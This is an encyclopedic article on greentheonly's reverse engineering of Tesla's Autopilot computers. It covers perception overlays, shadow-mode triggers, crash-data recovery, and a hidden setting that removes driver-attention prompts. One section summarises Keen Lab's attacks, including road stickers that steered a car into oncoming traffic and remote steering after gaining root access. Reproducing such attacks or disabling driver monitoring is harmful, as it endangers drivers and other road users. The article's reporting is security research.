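# Greentheonly's reverse engineering of Tesla Autopilot

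## Who greentheonly is and how he gets at the data

Greentheonly is the online name of a hacker who takes apart the driver-assistance computers in Tesla cars and publishes what he finds. He has done this since 2017 on the social network X and the owners' forum Tesla Motors Club. His posts cover what the software detects on the road, what the cars send back to Tesla, which features in the code are unused and, in later years, what a car's computer recorded before a crash.

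Outsiders can check little of this. Tesla makes the car, the computer and the software, and the car stores its records in a proprietary format. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026), a long account of a fatal Florida crash, calls the company the "sole custodian" of what its cars have seen and describes investigators as dependent on its cooperation. Two other deaths that the news site Electrek covered in 2026 show that dependence. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data showed driver assistance engaged when a Model Y turned left and killed a woman, and that Tesla holds the video. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company's data also showed the system engaged when a Tesla crossed a median and killed a man, but that the data was partly redacted.

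Greentheonly offers a second reading of data from damaged Teslas. *Washington Post* reporters Trisha Thadani and Faiz Siddiqui, quoted in FlowingData (2025), write that he already had a large following for recovering this data when lawyers in the Florida case turned to him.

### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla introduced Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in 2015. Kushner places it at Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation set by the engineering body SAE International, meaning that it handles steering and speed on certain roads while the driver remains in control. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a more capable package that can also change lanes and make turns. Despite its name, FSD requires the driver to stay attentive, as Autopilot does. Tesla cautions that none of its features can replace an attentive person at the wheel (Osmonbekov, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving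 makes seniors safer*, November 2026).

Tesla has changed the names under pressure from regulators. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, ruled that "Autopilot" misled buyers. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) records that Tesla then dropped the word from its California marketing and avoided a 30-day suspension. Tesla had earlier changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Kushner reports that Tesla sued in February 2026 to reverse the ruling.

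In January 2026, Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek (2026). It also replaced the $8,000 one-time purchase of FSD with a $99 monthly subscription. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe that autumn, after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading. The word "Autopilot" is still used in lawsuits over older cars and in the technical literature, where the computer that runs these features is called the Autopilot computer.

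### The computers in the car

From October 2016 Tesla built its cars with eight cameras that together cover every direction. They feed the Autopilot computer, a flat metal box above the glovebox, which runs the neural networks and stores camera and crash data. The media control unit, a separate computer behind the centre screen, stores navigation, phone and infotainment data. An investigator who has only the media control unit may learn that the driver was on the phone, but not whether the car had detected a truck ahead.

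Four generations of the Autopilot computer matter for greentheonly's work:

| Generation | In cars from | What is inside |
|---|---|---|
| HW2 | October 2016 | Nvidia Drive PX 2 platform |
| HW2.5 | August 2017 | The same platform with a second processor node |
| HW3 | April 2019 | Two identical chips of Tesla's own design |
| HW4 | January 2023 | Two newer Tesla chips, with twice the memory and four times the storage of HW3 |

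A finding about one hardware generation may not hold for the next. On HW2.5, for example, a team at the Chinese internet company Tencent found that the main cameras were connected to only one of the two Nvidia processors and concluded that the other did almost nothing. HW3 also has two processors, to provide redundancy. Teslarati's *Tesla starts activating HW3’s Autopilot Dual Redundancy in latest update* quotes a post by greentheonly, who had examined an HW3 software image and reported that the redundancy was "apparently live" in version 19.40.50.1.

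The hardware generation also affects which customers can get FSD without supervision. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said on an October 2026 earnings call that it would reach customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027. According to a shareholder question that went unanswered on the same call, Tesla has acknowledged that HW3 cars cannot support it. Lambert (2026) reports both points in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

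### From a licence dispute to a bug bounty

According to Kushner, greentheonly says his work began with a question about copyright. Some open-source licences let a company use code freely if it publishes the source. He believed that Tesla was using such code without publishing it, and he bought a computer from a salvaged car to prove it. Tesla's intellectual-property lawyers took his calls seriously, which made him more curious. He says a member of Tesla's security team then offered him $15,000 for each software flaw he resolved. Tesla did not answer Kushner's requests for comment, so greentheonly is the only source for that figure.

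These payments are bug bounties, which a company gives to outsiders who privately report security flaws so that it can fix them before anyone exploits them. Tesla's programme dates to 2014, according to a company statement in Packet Storm's *Researchers Trick Tesla Autopilot Into Steering Into Oncoming Traffic*. Someone who wants to keep looking inside the car loses a way in with each flaw he reports, because Tesla will fix it.

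Tesla has since softened this for the infotainment system. Under rules last updated in October 2025, a researcher who reports a new way to gain root access (full administrative control) to that system receives credentials to keep studying it, according to *Tesla Rewards Security Researchers With Root SSH Access*, a post on the blog of Basenor, a vendor. The offer described there does not extend to the Autopilot computer.

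He posts on X as greentheonly, often shortened to Green, and on Tesla Motors Club as verygreen. Other security researchers cite his early descriptions of the hardware under the second name. He told Kushner that he takes devices apart to stay sharp. In forum posts he is more pointed, saying that Tesla discloses so little about its progress that outsiders have to resort to such measures to learn anything about it. He has worked for Tesla's bounty and for people suing Tesla, so neither loyalty nor a grudge alone explains his record. Both kinds of work are relevant when reading the court cases.

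### Routes to the data

His richest source of data was his first Model X. He had root access to its Autopilot computer, so he could watch the software run on real roads. But a single car limited him to one set of hardware and the roads he drove, and he could watch the software only for as long as he had root access.

Around the end of 2017, Tesla overhauled the security of the Autopilot computer. Greentheonly wrote in the forum post *Seeing the world in autopilot, part deux* that it became "near impossible to maintain any sort of presence there". He had also lost the Model X by then, and information about Autopilot's inner workings became sparse.

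Greentheonly was able to return to the subject in 2018 because of a lucky purchase. He and his collaborators bought an HW2.5 computer on eBay for research, and it turned out to be a fully unlocked developer version on which they could change anything. Its software was old, but they learned a good deal from it about how Tesla collects data and records video. They could also install other software versions. They recorded their annotated drives through Paris on version 18.34, so the footage is fair evidence of what that release detected.

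The unit did not come with Tesla's own program for displaying the results, so the collaborators had to work out what the stored values meant. Another forum member, DamianXVI, wrote the code that drew the values over the video. Greentheonly acknowledged that "we do not fully understand all the values either". A box around a pedestrian in these videos is real output from the car, but some of the labels and colours are the team's interpretation.

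Volunteer owners around the world contributed footage. The team also offered to install a chosen software version in a volunteer's car and record situations people asked to see, such as a stopped fire engine. This gave them more kinds of road than one owner could cover. But they depended on people willing to lend a car with compatible hardware, preferably HW2.5, so the results are a collection of cases and cannot be used to estimate an error rate for Tesla's fleet.

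Parts can reveal new hardware before customers have it. In February 2023 greentheonly showed an HW4 computer that he said came from a Model X. He said Tesla was building such cars but not yet delivering them. According to Teslarati (2023), the computer's shape was too different from that of earlier units for it to fit into older cars, as Elon Musk had said on an earnings call. Examining a bare computer can reveal its connectors, chips and dimensions, but not how the car drives.

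Researchers can study firmware, the software installed on the car's computers, without a car. Armstrong reports in *Tesla's Hardware 4* that greentheonly used firmware samples to identify which version of HW4 Tesla was shipping, and found that it supported two camera layouts, the existing one and another with added cameras. Code is good evidence that someone at Tesla worked on a feature but weak evidence that customers have it, because the feature may be switched off, abandoned or meant for another model. In version 18.34, greentheonly found traces of code for local maps and for recognising traffic lights, but noted that none of it seemed to be enabled. The Tencent team also found an entry for a "selfie" camera that their test car did not have.

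### Two other teams inside the same computer

Greentheonly's claims are easier to trust because he isn't the only outsider to have examined Autopilot. Tencent Keen Security Lab had root access to the Autopilot computer of a Model S with HW2.5 and described its findings in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The paper credits verygreen on the hardware and says that people had discussed the software much less.

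The paper's account of that software supports the general picture in his posts. Camera images pass through a preparation step into neural networks, and one large network does most of the lane and object detection. A separate program collects snapshots, which are packages of images and system data that the car can send to Tesla. The paper includes a caveat, similar to greentheonly's own, that its reconstruction may not match Tesla's original design.

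Keen Lab then tested what an attacker could do:

- An image on a television in front of the windscreen started the automatic wipers on a dry day.
- A few small stickers on the road at a junction led a car on Autopilot into the lane for oncoming traffic. Making a real lane line disappear was much harder, because the patches had to be so large that a driver would notice them.
- With root access, the team steered the car with a wireless game controller, even when the driver had not switched Autopilot on.

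Tencent Keen Security Lab printed Tesla's reply to each point beside its findings. Tesla called the television test unrealistic. On the stickers, it said that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. It said that it had fixed the flaw behind the steering demonstration with security updates in 2017 and 2018, both before the team reported the research, and that the flaw had never affected a customer.

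Keen Lab's access worked on software 2018.6.1 and, according to the paper, was fixed in 2018.24, so the 2017 update cannot have closed every way in. Greentheonly's "near impossible" also needs qualifying, since a well-funded laboratory still gained access in early 2018. Both accounts still agree with Tesla's that the company was locking the computer down in this period.

Five years later a much smaller team got in again. Christian Werling, Niclas Kühnapfel and Hans-Niklas Jacob, doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin, gained root access with tools that cost about €600, according to Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data*. They presented the work on 27 December 2023 at the congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. According to their abstract, CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), they could extract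 program code, user data and cryptographic keys, including the unique key each computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. They also found a hidden hands-free setting that greentheonly had made public that June.

SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'* notes that the team recovered a video with GPS coordinates that the car's previous owner had deleted but the computer had not yet overwritten. The recovery bears directly on greentheonly's later work with crashed cars, because it is evidence from people with no part in any lawsuit that deleting a file on such a computer does not immediately destroy it. The Berlin team also argued more broadly that the protections that keep Tesla's code from competitors keep camera recordings and sensor data from third parties who could use them to investigate crashes.

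### What remains possible

Greentheonly does not appear to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 how much of Tesla's current hardware he can still read. His recent work suggests that he gets data mainly from hardware in his physical possession. In October 2024, for the case that later went to trial in Miami, he copied the data from a 2019 Model S's Autopilot computer by working directly on the chips, without Tesla's software. A chip from a wreck preserves only that car's last records, so this does not replace the root access to working cars that he lost in 2017, which showed him each new software version as Tesla released it.

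Tesla parts are still available. *Setting Up Tesla Model 3's Computer For Bug Hunting* (Posch, March 2026) describes a researcher who owned no Tesla and set up a Model 3's computer without the rest of the car to take part in the bug bounty. Greentheonly has moved on to newer cars. According to Kushner, he is working with a forensic specialist on a fatal Illinois crash in which a 2025 Tesla drove into a tractor-trailer. A car of that year has HW4. Kushner does not report whether the two have recovered anything from it.

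## Drawing what the car detects

The Autopilot computer uses camera images to calculate each object's type, position, speed and other properties many times a second. Nobody can read the resulting numbers fast enough to check them against the road, so in 2018 greentheonly and DamianXVI drew them over the camera footage. The resulting augmented video lets viewers compare the street with what the software detected at the same moment.

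### From radar circles to Paris

Their first pictures, in mid-2018, used radar data. Greentheonly still had snapshots from his lost Model X, with radar readings stored beside the images, and DamianXVI worked out how to overlay the readings on the images. Electrek's *A rare look at what Tesla Autopilot can see and interpret* explains that each radar return became a circle, coloured by whether the object was moving and drawn larger the closer it was. Some circles appeared in empty air because the radar measured height poorly.

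Another batch of snapshots, from March 2018 and firmware 2018.10.4, came with a list of the objects Autopilot was tracking. In one, the software had detected a stopped work truck and given it a 25% rating as an obstacle. Greentheonly thought this disproved a popular theory that Autopilot could not see stopped vehicles, but he added that it "might see and ignore them", which the snapshot could neither confirm nor rule out.

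With the unlocked computer from eBay, the pair could record whole drives instead of snapshots, and they published two drives through Paris in September 2018. They first recorded video from the main front camera together with the computer's internal values, so that they could match each value to a moment in the drive. DamianXVI then worked out what the values meant by comparing them with the scene. For example, a number that falls steadily as the car nears a parked van is probably the distance to the van. His code drew the values he understood onto the video. Many of these values describe points in three dimensions, and drawing them on a two-dimensional frame can put a line slightly off the road even where the car had placed it correctly.

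*Seeing the world in autopilot, part deux*, greentheonly's post with the videos, describes these outputs:

| Output | How the video shows it | What greentheonly said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Object type | Text and a coloured box: red for vehicles, purple for trucks, yellow for pedestrians, green for bicycles, blue for motorcycles | The software mislabels some objects |
| Confidence | A percentage after the type | "Probably" how sure the software is of the label |
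| Distance and relative speed | Figures beside the object | Apparently from cameras alone; fairly accurate, though distance is sometimes wrong |
| Radar match | Whether the object is moving | Present only if the radar also picked up the object |
| Lane and road boundaries | Coloured lines | The colours mark different types, but he did not know which |
| Drivable space | Green fill on the road | "Possible driving space" |
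| Predicted path | A transparent orange ribbon | Where Autopilot expects to go, "or so we think"; it rises and falls with hills |

### What the software found in Paris

Electrek noted that a person drove the car, so the videos are evidence of what firmware 18.34 detected, not of how Autopilot would have handled the streets.

The software did well in some crowded scenes, detecting about 20 pedestrians at once at 19:48 in the city video. At 01:17 a row of traffic cones narrowed the green area, so objects that fit none of the labelled types could still affect the area marked as drivable. The software also drew turn lanes before their markings came into view. Greentheonly considered this an advanced feature but noted that some of the lanes (04:12, 08:10) had no markings.

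It also mistook a container for a vehicle (02:23) and a poster for a pedestrian (06:52), and it missed a real pedestrian in a reddish jacket (03:31). Greentheonly joked that people in places full of Teslas should avoid red. One case cannot show that the colour caused the miss, and a commenter on his later footage made the same joke about a white jacket. Missing a pedestrian is the more serious error, but false detections matter too, because braking for a poster can endanger the traffic behind.

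At 14:00 the car nearly collided with another on its left, and greentheonly wrote that Autopilot "did not warn". The software may have failed to detect the other car, or it may have detected it and determined that no warning was needed. A car close alongside could also have been outside the images the software analyzed. SF Magazine gives the main camera a 50-degree field of view, and greentheonly found that version 18.34 used the side cameras for little except measuring light. According to Electrek, another forum member, jimmy_d, who studied the neural networks, found that the version 8 network took images from only two of the front cameras.

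In the motorway video, the green area wrongly extended over a gore, the painted triangle between a motorway and its exit, at 3:55. At 4:08, the software correctly left out a gore surrounded by bollards. In these two scenes, it responded to physical barriers but not to painted markings meant to keep drivers off.

### Why the boxes flicker

Boxes and lane lines in the Paris videos blink on and off, and a forum member asked whether the drawing code was at fault. Greentheonly replied that the flicker was real and told him to watch the number on each box, which is the ID Autopilot gives each object it tracks. When a box disappeared and came back, it had a new number, so the software had lost the object and then registered it as a new one. If the drawing code had skipped a frame, the number would have stayed the same. Greentheonly added that lines also flickered on the car's instrument display,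 which Tesla's own software draws.

Tesla's engineers have interpreted flicker the same way. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, flickering boxes helped them recognize that Autopilot had trouble with partly hidden stop signs.

Other faults in the footage did come from the team. The picture sometimes breaks up because their recorder read an image while the computer was replacing it. The colours are also partly invented, since the cameras do not record full colour.

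### How far to trust the pictures

Greentheonly had never seen the displays that Tesla's developers use, so he could not check the drawings against them. The pair had also decoded only some of the values, so a missing label can mean either that the software had no such information or that the pair had not found it.

The camera footage can also mislead, because viewers can easily assume the software detects everyone they see in the street. The pair made a third video showing only the boxes, lines and green area on an empty background, which Electrek considered the more accurate picture of the information Autopilot had. SF Magazine, writing about the version with footage, concluded that Autopilot's view was "far more comprehensive" than a human's. Eight cameras cover more directions than two eyes, but the software had still missed a pedestrian in front of the car.

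Greentheonly called the videos the first independent third-party verification "of any self-driving system ever", except perhaps for comma.ai, which publishes its driver-assistance software for anyone to inspect. Electrek repeated the claim with approval, but it is too broad. Outsiders had tested self-driving cars a decade earlier, in the 2007 Urban Challenge, where the US defence research agency DARPA put teams' cars through its own qualifying trials. Galejs, Krishnamurthy and Williams describe the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's entry. Autopilot is also a driver-assistance system rather than a self-driving one, and verifying it would require comparing everything the software found with a count of everything on the road, whereas the pair picked out moments by eye.

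The claim that the Paris videos were the first of their kind is easier to defend if it covers only independent work. Carmakers had already published similar pictures, including a 2016 Tesla demonstration in which coloured boxes marked cars, signs and lanes, according to Green Car Reports. But the companies chose that footage, and greentheonly dismissed Tesla's as mostly a publicity stunt. The Paris videos showed long drives on a customer release and were published, with their errors listed, by people Tesla had not helped. Apart from comma.ai's open software, neither greentheonly nor Electrek knew of an earlier case.

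### Version 9 and all eight cameras

Much of this was out of date within weeks. In October 2018 Tesla released version 9, which used all eight cameras. Jimmy_d found that a single network now handled every camera, took in larger images and had about five times as many parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. He inferred an enormous gain in capacity. Elon Musk replied that this was a significant overestimate and put the gain at about 400% in useful operations per second, which measures computing work, not accuracy.

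Greentheonly published new footage that month in *Seeing the world in Autopilot V9 (part three?)*, but his recording method limited what it could show. The computer could write only 80 megabytes a second to storage, so he kept 9 frames a second from the side cameras and 6 from the wide-angle one, out of the 36 that the car received. Detections in those views sometimes look misplaced only because of the missing frames. He left out the rear camera because its feed to Autopilot often failed. The software ran detection separately on each camera, so he could not simply join the views into one panorama of detected objects.

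The new videos had three-dimensional boxes around vehicles. Ali (2018) reported these as an improvement in Tesla's software, while greentheonly listed them among DamianXVI's improvements to the drawing. Both may be right. A participant in the forum thread said that the data first appeared in software 18.39.6, so Tesla may have added the data and DamianXVI may then have drawn it.

When Greentheonly's car came across a tyre lying on a highway, the software did not mark it as something to avoid. He concluded that version 9 did not handle such hazards "at all". Tesla later listed better recognition of debris, potholes and small animals in the release notes for FSD v15, which reached its first users in November 2026, according to *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

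### Tesla's own view

In December 2020 greentheonly got into the developer mode of a car with FSD and switched on "Augmented Vision", Tesla's own live display of camera images with detections and the planned path drawn over them. He no longer had to guess what the values meant. Electrek reported that he posted more than five minutes of driving with the display on. Tangermann's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Code Contains Secret “Augmented Reality View”* quotes a post praising the detection of a stop line, a feature that had been dormant code in version 18.34. The display also showed a 31% probability that the car was indoors.

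In mid-2021 he released a view of the network that FSD used to estimate depth. Tesla was then dropping radar, so cameras had to provide distances without it, and the radar match shown in the Paris videos was becoming obsolete. Lambert, in *Hacker shows what Tesla Full Self-Driving’s vision depth perception neural net can see*, reported that the network running in the car used only the main front camera and had a lower resolution than Tesla had shown in a presentation.

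### What a drawn box means after end-to-end driving

All these pictures come from a period when Tesla's neural networks described the scene and code written by programmers used that description to decide what to do. If the networks missed a pedestrian, the code would not brake for that person, although another output, such as drivable space, might still have kept the car away. A missing box was therefore fairly good evidence about how the car would drive.

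In December 2020, Greentheonly found that Tesla had already begun to move decisions about right of way from C++ code to neural networks, as Tesla Oracle's *Tesla is migrating from programming logic to Neural Net* reported. FSD v12 went much further in early 2024, replacing more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets with "a single end-to-end neural network", according to release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Fortune (2025) dates the same change for the rest of FSD's driving to the end of September 2024.

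An end-to-end network turns camera images into steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, said that it "no longer is doing explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries. It can still output these detections on request, but he called everything except the control commands "auxiliary". In one example he showed, a car ahead spun out on a highway, and FSD began to brake while that car was still moving away from the Tesla's path, before it hit a barrier and bounced back. Boxes drawn over that scene would have shown a vehicle leaving the lane, which is no reason to brake.

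Yet Tesla uses such outputs to explain driving errors. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, compared them to reasoning traces that help the network reach the right action. If a car parks too close to another, engineers can check whether the network misjudged the geometry. Tesla can also test such an explanation in a way greentheonly can't, by replaying the scene in a simulator, moving one object and seeing whether the driving changes. A recording shows only that a box and a braking command occurred together.

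How much has changed also depends on a design that Tesla has not fully published. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, a rival company, who points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, which can still have separate parts. The article suggests that Tesla may play down how many separate parts it keeps. If Tesla's system still has a separate perception stage, that stage's outputs are still a good guide to what the driving stage receives.

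Based on Tesla's description, though, the inference is weaker than it was in 2018. A box around a pedestrian still shows that the network extracted enough from the images to place a person there, but a missing box proves less because the network may steer using information that it never represents as a box. Recordings from older software, including the augmented video that lawyers later showed to a Miami jury, are still as informative as they were.

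Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla now gives drivers a richer picture through Tesla Reality View, a feature of FSD v15 that recreates the surrounding street in real time and shows the car's planned turns and parking spots. According to 凤凰网, Musk says the car's AI computer generates this view as video, without a game engine. Generated video can look complete even where the network's confidence is low, whereas the cruder Paris overlays printed a confidence figure beside each object.

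## Checking Tesla's claims about shadow mode and driver monitoring

The access that let greentheonly draw what a car detects also let him compare Tesla's public statements with the code in his own car. His 2017 findings concerned "shadow mode", Tesla's name for driving software that runs in the background without controlling the car. In 2023 he found a hidden setting that removes the prompts to pay attention, and the US road-safety regulator asked Tesla to explain it.

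### Three claims under one name

The term "shadow mode" dates from October 2016, when Tesla introduced its HW2 cars. According to The Verge Today's *Tesla’s new Autopilot will run in ‘shadow mode’* (2016), the cars would run Autopilot in this mode to let Tesla gather statistics on false positives and false negatives. False positives are cases where the software would have acted unnecessarily, such as by braking for an empty road, and false negatives are cases where it would have failed to act when it should. Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in ‘Shadow Mode’* presented the plan as a contest between the driver and the machine.

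Since then the name has covered three separate claims:

- The car runs driving software in the background, with no control over steering or speed.
- The car compares what that software would have done with what the driver did, and reports the differences to Tesla.
- Tesla's software thereby learns from all the driving its customers do.

A car could run software in the background and throw the results away. It could also make comparisons constantly while Tesla collected too few of them to learn much.

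In some early uses, "shadow mode" meant only that software ran in the background. In January 2017 Electrek reported that about 1,000 cars had received working Autopilot features for HW2, while others had a version that gathered data but did not control the car. Later that year Tesla warned buyers of HW2.5 cars that features would operate in shadow mode during a calibration period, according to Electrek's *Tesla adds ‘calibration period’ for vehicles with new ‘Autopilot 2.5 hardware’*, so for those buyers the term meant little more than that the features were not available yet.

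Tesla claimed much more in its letters to the California DMV, which runs the state's programme for testing self-driving cars. In the letter on its 2017 testing, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, the company wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars "test autonomous technology in 'shadow mode' during their normal operation", and that it could therefore "use billions of miles of real-world driving data". A year later Tesla told the DMV that it had tested no cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads, and again pointed to its customers' driving. This second letter, quoted by Electrek, described the method more carefully: "we may run features in the background". That wording does not specify how often this happens or in how many cars.

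Tesla made the comparison claim most clearly in its July 2019 letter to shareholders, when discussing stop signs and traffic lights. Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot’s stop sign, traffic light recognition and response* quotes Tesla as writing that shadow mode "compares our software algorithm to real-world driver behavior" in tens of millions of instances. For example, if a driver stops where the software expected to continue, the software may have missed a stop sign. If the driver continues where the software would have stopped, it may have detected a red light that was not there. The quoted passage does not cover what the cars sent back about those instances.

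### What his car recorded in 2017

Teslarati reported that firmware 2017.32 logged each time a driver intervened by using the steering wheel, the brake or the Autopilot stalk. Members of Tesla Motors Club were working from a log that greentheonly had supplied. One of them, mitchellh3, thought Tesla was preparing to collect far more data on failures of Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, but could not tell whether it had begun, because some of the values might always have been zero.

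The log supports part of the comparison claim, because each intervention is a disagreement between the driver and the software. But these disagreements occur when a driver overrules Autopilot. A record of them contains no information about shadow mode, in which the person drives and the software only calculates what it would have done.

Greentheonly learned more from the system that saves snapshots. Tesla sends the car a trigger, which is a condition written in terms of values the Autopilot computer already calculates. The car checks the condition as it drives. When the values satisfy it, the car saves a snapshot, which it may later upload to Tesla. (A crash also sets off a snapshot, and those became important in court.)

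In November 2017, one trigger on Greentheonly's car was set to capture scenes labeled "construction". When the car encountered such a scene, it saved an image, which he posted in a forum thread where Snuffysasa had been asking which cameras the software was using. Other triggers were for "Confusing lanes", "barrier" and slopes up or down. He wrote about "snapshotting logic" and labels, while Electrek's *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort* connected the find to shadow mode.

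The construction snapshot is good evidence that the software runs in the background. The car had to classify the scene before the trigger could fire, and it did this for Tesla's purposes rather than the driver's. The snapshot does not test the comparison claim, because the trigger condition Greentheonly described depended only on the scene and would have been met whether the driver slowed for the roadworks or drove straight through.

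That same day the car gave two forward collision warnings and logged neither. He found the likely reason in a condition that restricted a trigger to cars whose "vehicle_model" field was 3, which his car apparently did not match. Forum members guessed that 3 meant the Model 3, but one pointed out that the number alone did not prove it, and a reply conceded that nobody would know until someone got inside a Model 3.

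The requests on his car also expired after only 23 hours. He got round the limit and kept driving, but collected only a few slope snapshots. Many of the "slope up" images also contained a downhill stretch, and he could not work out how the network had chosen between the uphill and downhill labels.

The model restriction and the time limit are both evidence against the claim that Tesla learns from all driving. A forward collision warning means the software calculated a danger of crashing, though the driver may have seen none. A system built to learn from every such disagreement would keep a record of the warning. His car did not keep records of two warnings in one day, apparently because Tesla wanted them from a different model.

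### How much of the driving reaches Tesla

Forum members used such findings to estimate how much driving data Tesla's cars upload. In one thread, strangecosmos argued that Tesla could train a network to imitate drivers, using records of what drivers faced and did over millions or billions of miles. An opponent replied that, judging by verygreen's research, the cars upload only about 0.1% of their driving data. Another participant called even 0.1% "a great exaggeration". Neither showed a calculation, so the exchange supports only the conclusion that the share is very small.

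Tesla can also tell cars to respond to a trigger only some of the time. EVNow, another forum member, linked to a post by greentheonly and wrote that Tesla was requesting data at low rates. EVNow inferred that Tesla already had more than enough cars to capture the unusual situations it was then studying. But a low rate makes extremely rare events harder to record. One participant in the strangecosmos thread imagined a trigger with a 0.01% chance of firing and an event that happens once a year to a single car in the fleet. Tesla would wait 10,000 years, on average, to record that event.

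Tesla's own documents also indicate that the cars send back only some of their data. According to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, cars collect video clips for fleet learning "only in limited scenarios", and owners must opt in. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* says that, by default, the car processes camera data without sending it anywhere.

Tesla can reasonably defend its "billions of miles" because its cars could examine every mile they drive and send back only the useful moments. The company would then benefit from the whole distance while storing little of it, but how much it benefits would depend on the triggers that select those moments. If the software misses a pedestrian and the driver does nothing unusual, the event may not activate any trigger, and Tesla may never learn of the mistake.

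Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI team, described a system of this kind at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2021. To build a network that would let cameras replace radar, his team trained a first version and ran it in shadow mode in customers' cars, with 221 triggers to catch likely mistakes. They corrected the labels on the clips that came back, retrained the network and sent it out again, for seven rounds in all. Some triggers detected conflicts within the software, such as a mismatch between radar and camera readings. At least one depended on the driver, and fired when the driver did not brake even though the software calculated that the car ahead was slowing sharply.

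This account from inside Tesla goes further than anything greentheonly found in 2017. It directly describes background software, comparison with a driver's behaviour, and learning from the results. The finished set held a million clips of about ten seconds each, or roughly 2,800 hours. Even at a constant 70 miles per hour, that is less than 200,000 miles of driving. "Learning from billions of miles" is a poor description of a training set that size, although Tesla picked those miles from a far larger number, and a few well-chosen seconds may be more useful for training than hours of empty motorway.

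Greentheonly may also have seen a complete driving system running in the background. Torque News' *Tesla FSD v11 in Shadow Mode and Why This Matters* reported that he had tweeted about FSD version 11, which combined Tesla's motorway and city software, running in shadow mode on Tesla cars. The article is mainly about a YouTuber's video and does not establish what Greentheonly had observed. If the report is right, it adds to the evidence that Tesla ran software in the background, but it does not indicate that the cars were comparing version 11's choices with their drivers'.

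### What one hacked car can show

Tesla could have treated Greentheonly's car differently from others. If it knew a hacker had the car, it might have stopped sending requests or sent only harmless ones. But the car received triggers in November 2017 and saved snapshots, so Tesla had not cut it off completely. The car also held a condition meant for another model, which suggests that Tesla sent some requests widely and left each car to determine whether they applied. Greentheonly could therefore learn something about what Tesla wanted from cars he had never touched, though he could not rule out further requests sent only to selected cars.

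The main weakness of the 0.1% estimate is that it is based on so few cars. The small sample matters less for the claim about all driving, because a single car that fails to record collision warnings is enough to show that Tesla was not collecting everything.

The most serious doubt concerns the comparison claim. A car could record a difference between driver and software as a few numbers in its ordinary logs, without sending a snapshot with pictures, and Tesla acknowledges that its cars may generate diagnostic logs and Autopilot data continuously. Root access let greentheonly inspect the software as well as the data leaving the car, so he was less likely to miss such a channel, but he never published a complete inventory. His 2017 findings are also too old to settle whether what Tesla told shareholders in 2019 was true. The closest he came to settling that was finding dormant traffic-light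 code in version 18.34, but Tesla had nearly a year to switch it on before then.

### "Elon mode"

His other well-known check concerned the prompts that keep a driver attentive, which owners call "the nag". A Tesla on Autopilot or FSD regularly prompts the driver to put some pressure on the steering wheel. According to Taylor (2023), in *Hacker claims to have uncovered Tesla's 'Elon Mode'*, the car first shows a symbol and flashes the screen, then beeps, and a driver who keeps ignoring the prompts can lose the use of Autopilot for several weeks.

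On 15 June 2023 greentheonly posted about a setting that removes the steering-wheel prompts and changes some other behaviour. He said it "could be controlled remotely" but was not visible to users, according to Tesla North's *Federal Regulators Probe Tesla’s ‘Elon Mode’ Amid Safety Concerns* (2023). He called it "Elon mode", which many news reports took for Tesla's own name. Electrek spoke to him and corrected the mistake in *Tesla Autopilot’s ‘Elon Mode’ is not really called that*. Its later article, *Tesla Autopilot’s ‘Elon Mode’ draws attention from regulators*, said Tesla's label in the software suggested "executive testing".

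He guessed from the label that Elon Musk probably used the setting to try out new versions. Electrek suggested that the setting could help explain why Musk so often talks about drives without intervention, but a driver who gets no prompts may still have to grab the wheel when the car makes a mistake.

Greentheonly drove nearly 600 miles with the setting on, using FSD version 11.4.3, and told Electrek that he had about two hours of footage without a prompt. CleanTechnica's *What Is Tesla FSD Beta “Elon Mode” And What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) quotes him as saying that braking was "less intense" and that he suspected other changes he had not fully explored. He used FSD only on highways and found it decent there, but it changed lanes unnecessarily, sometimes stayed behind a slow car it should have passed, and sometimes slowed down because of a car in the next lane. He arrived five minutes late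 and blamed "FSD foolishness". Taylor also lists trouble with debris and potholes.

He thought FSD would be worth $15,000, its price at the time, if Tesla offered it at Level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road under certain conditions. He wrote that the faults annoyed him mainly because he had to watch the car: "If I was just reading some book/website — I'd not notice." He gave this as a reason other owners were so happy with the system. It is also a good argument for the prompts, because a driver who no longer notices needless lane changes is unlikely to notice a dangerous one.

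His Tesla had no camera facing the driver, so the drive could not show what the setting does in later models, which use one to check whether the driver is looking at the road. In those cars, the setting might remove only the steering-wheel prompts or the camera's warnings as well.

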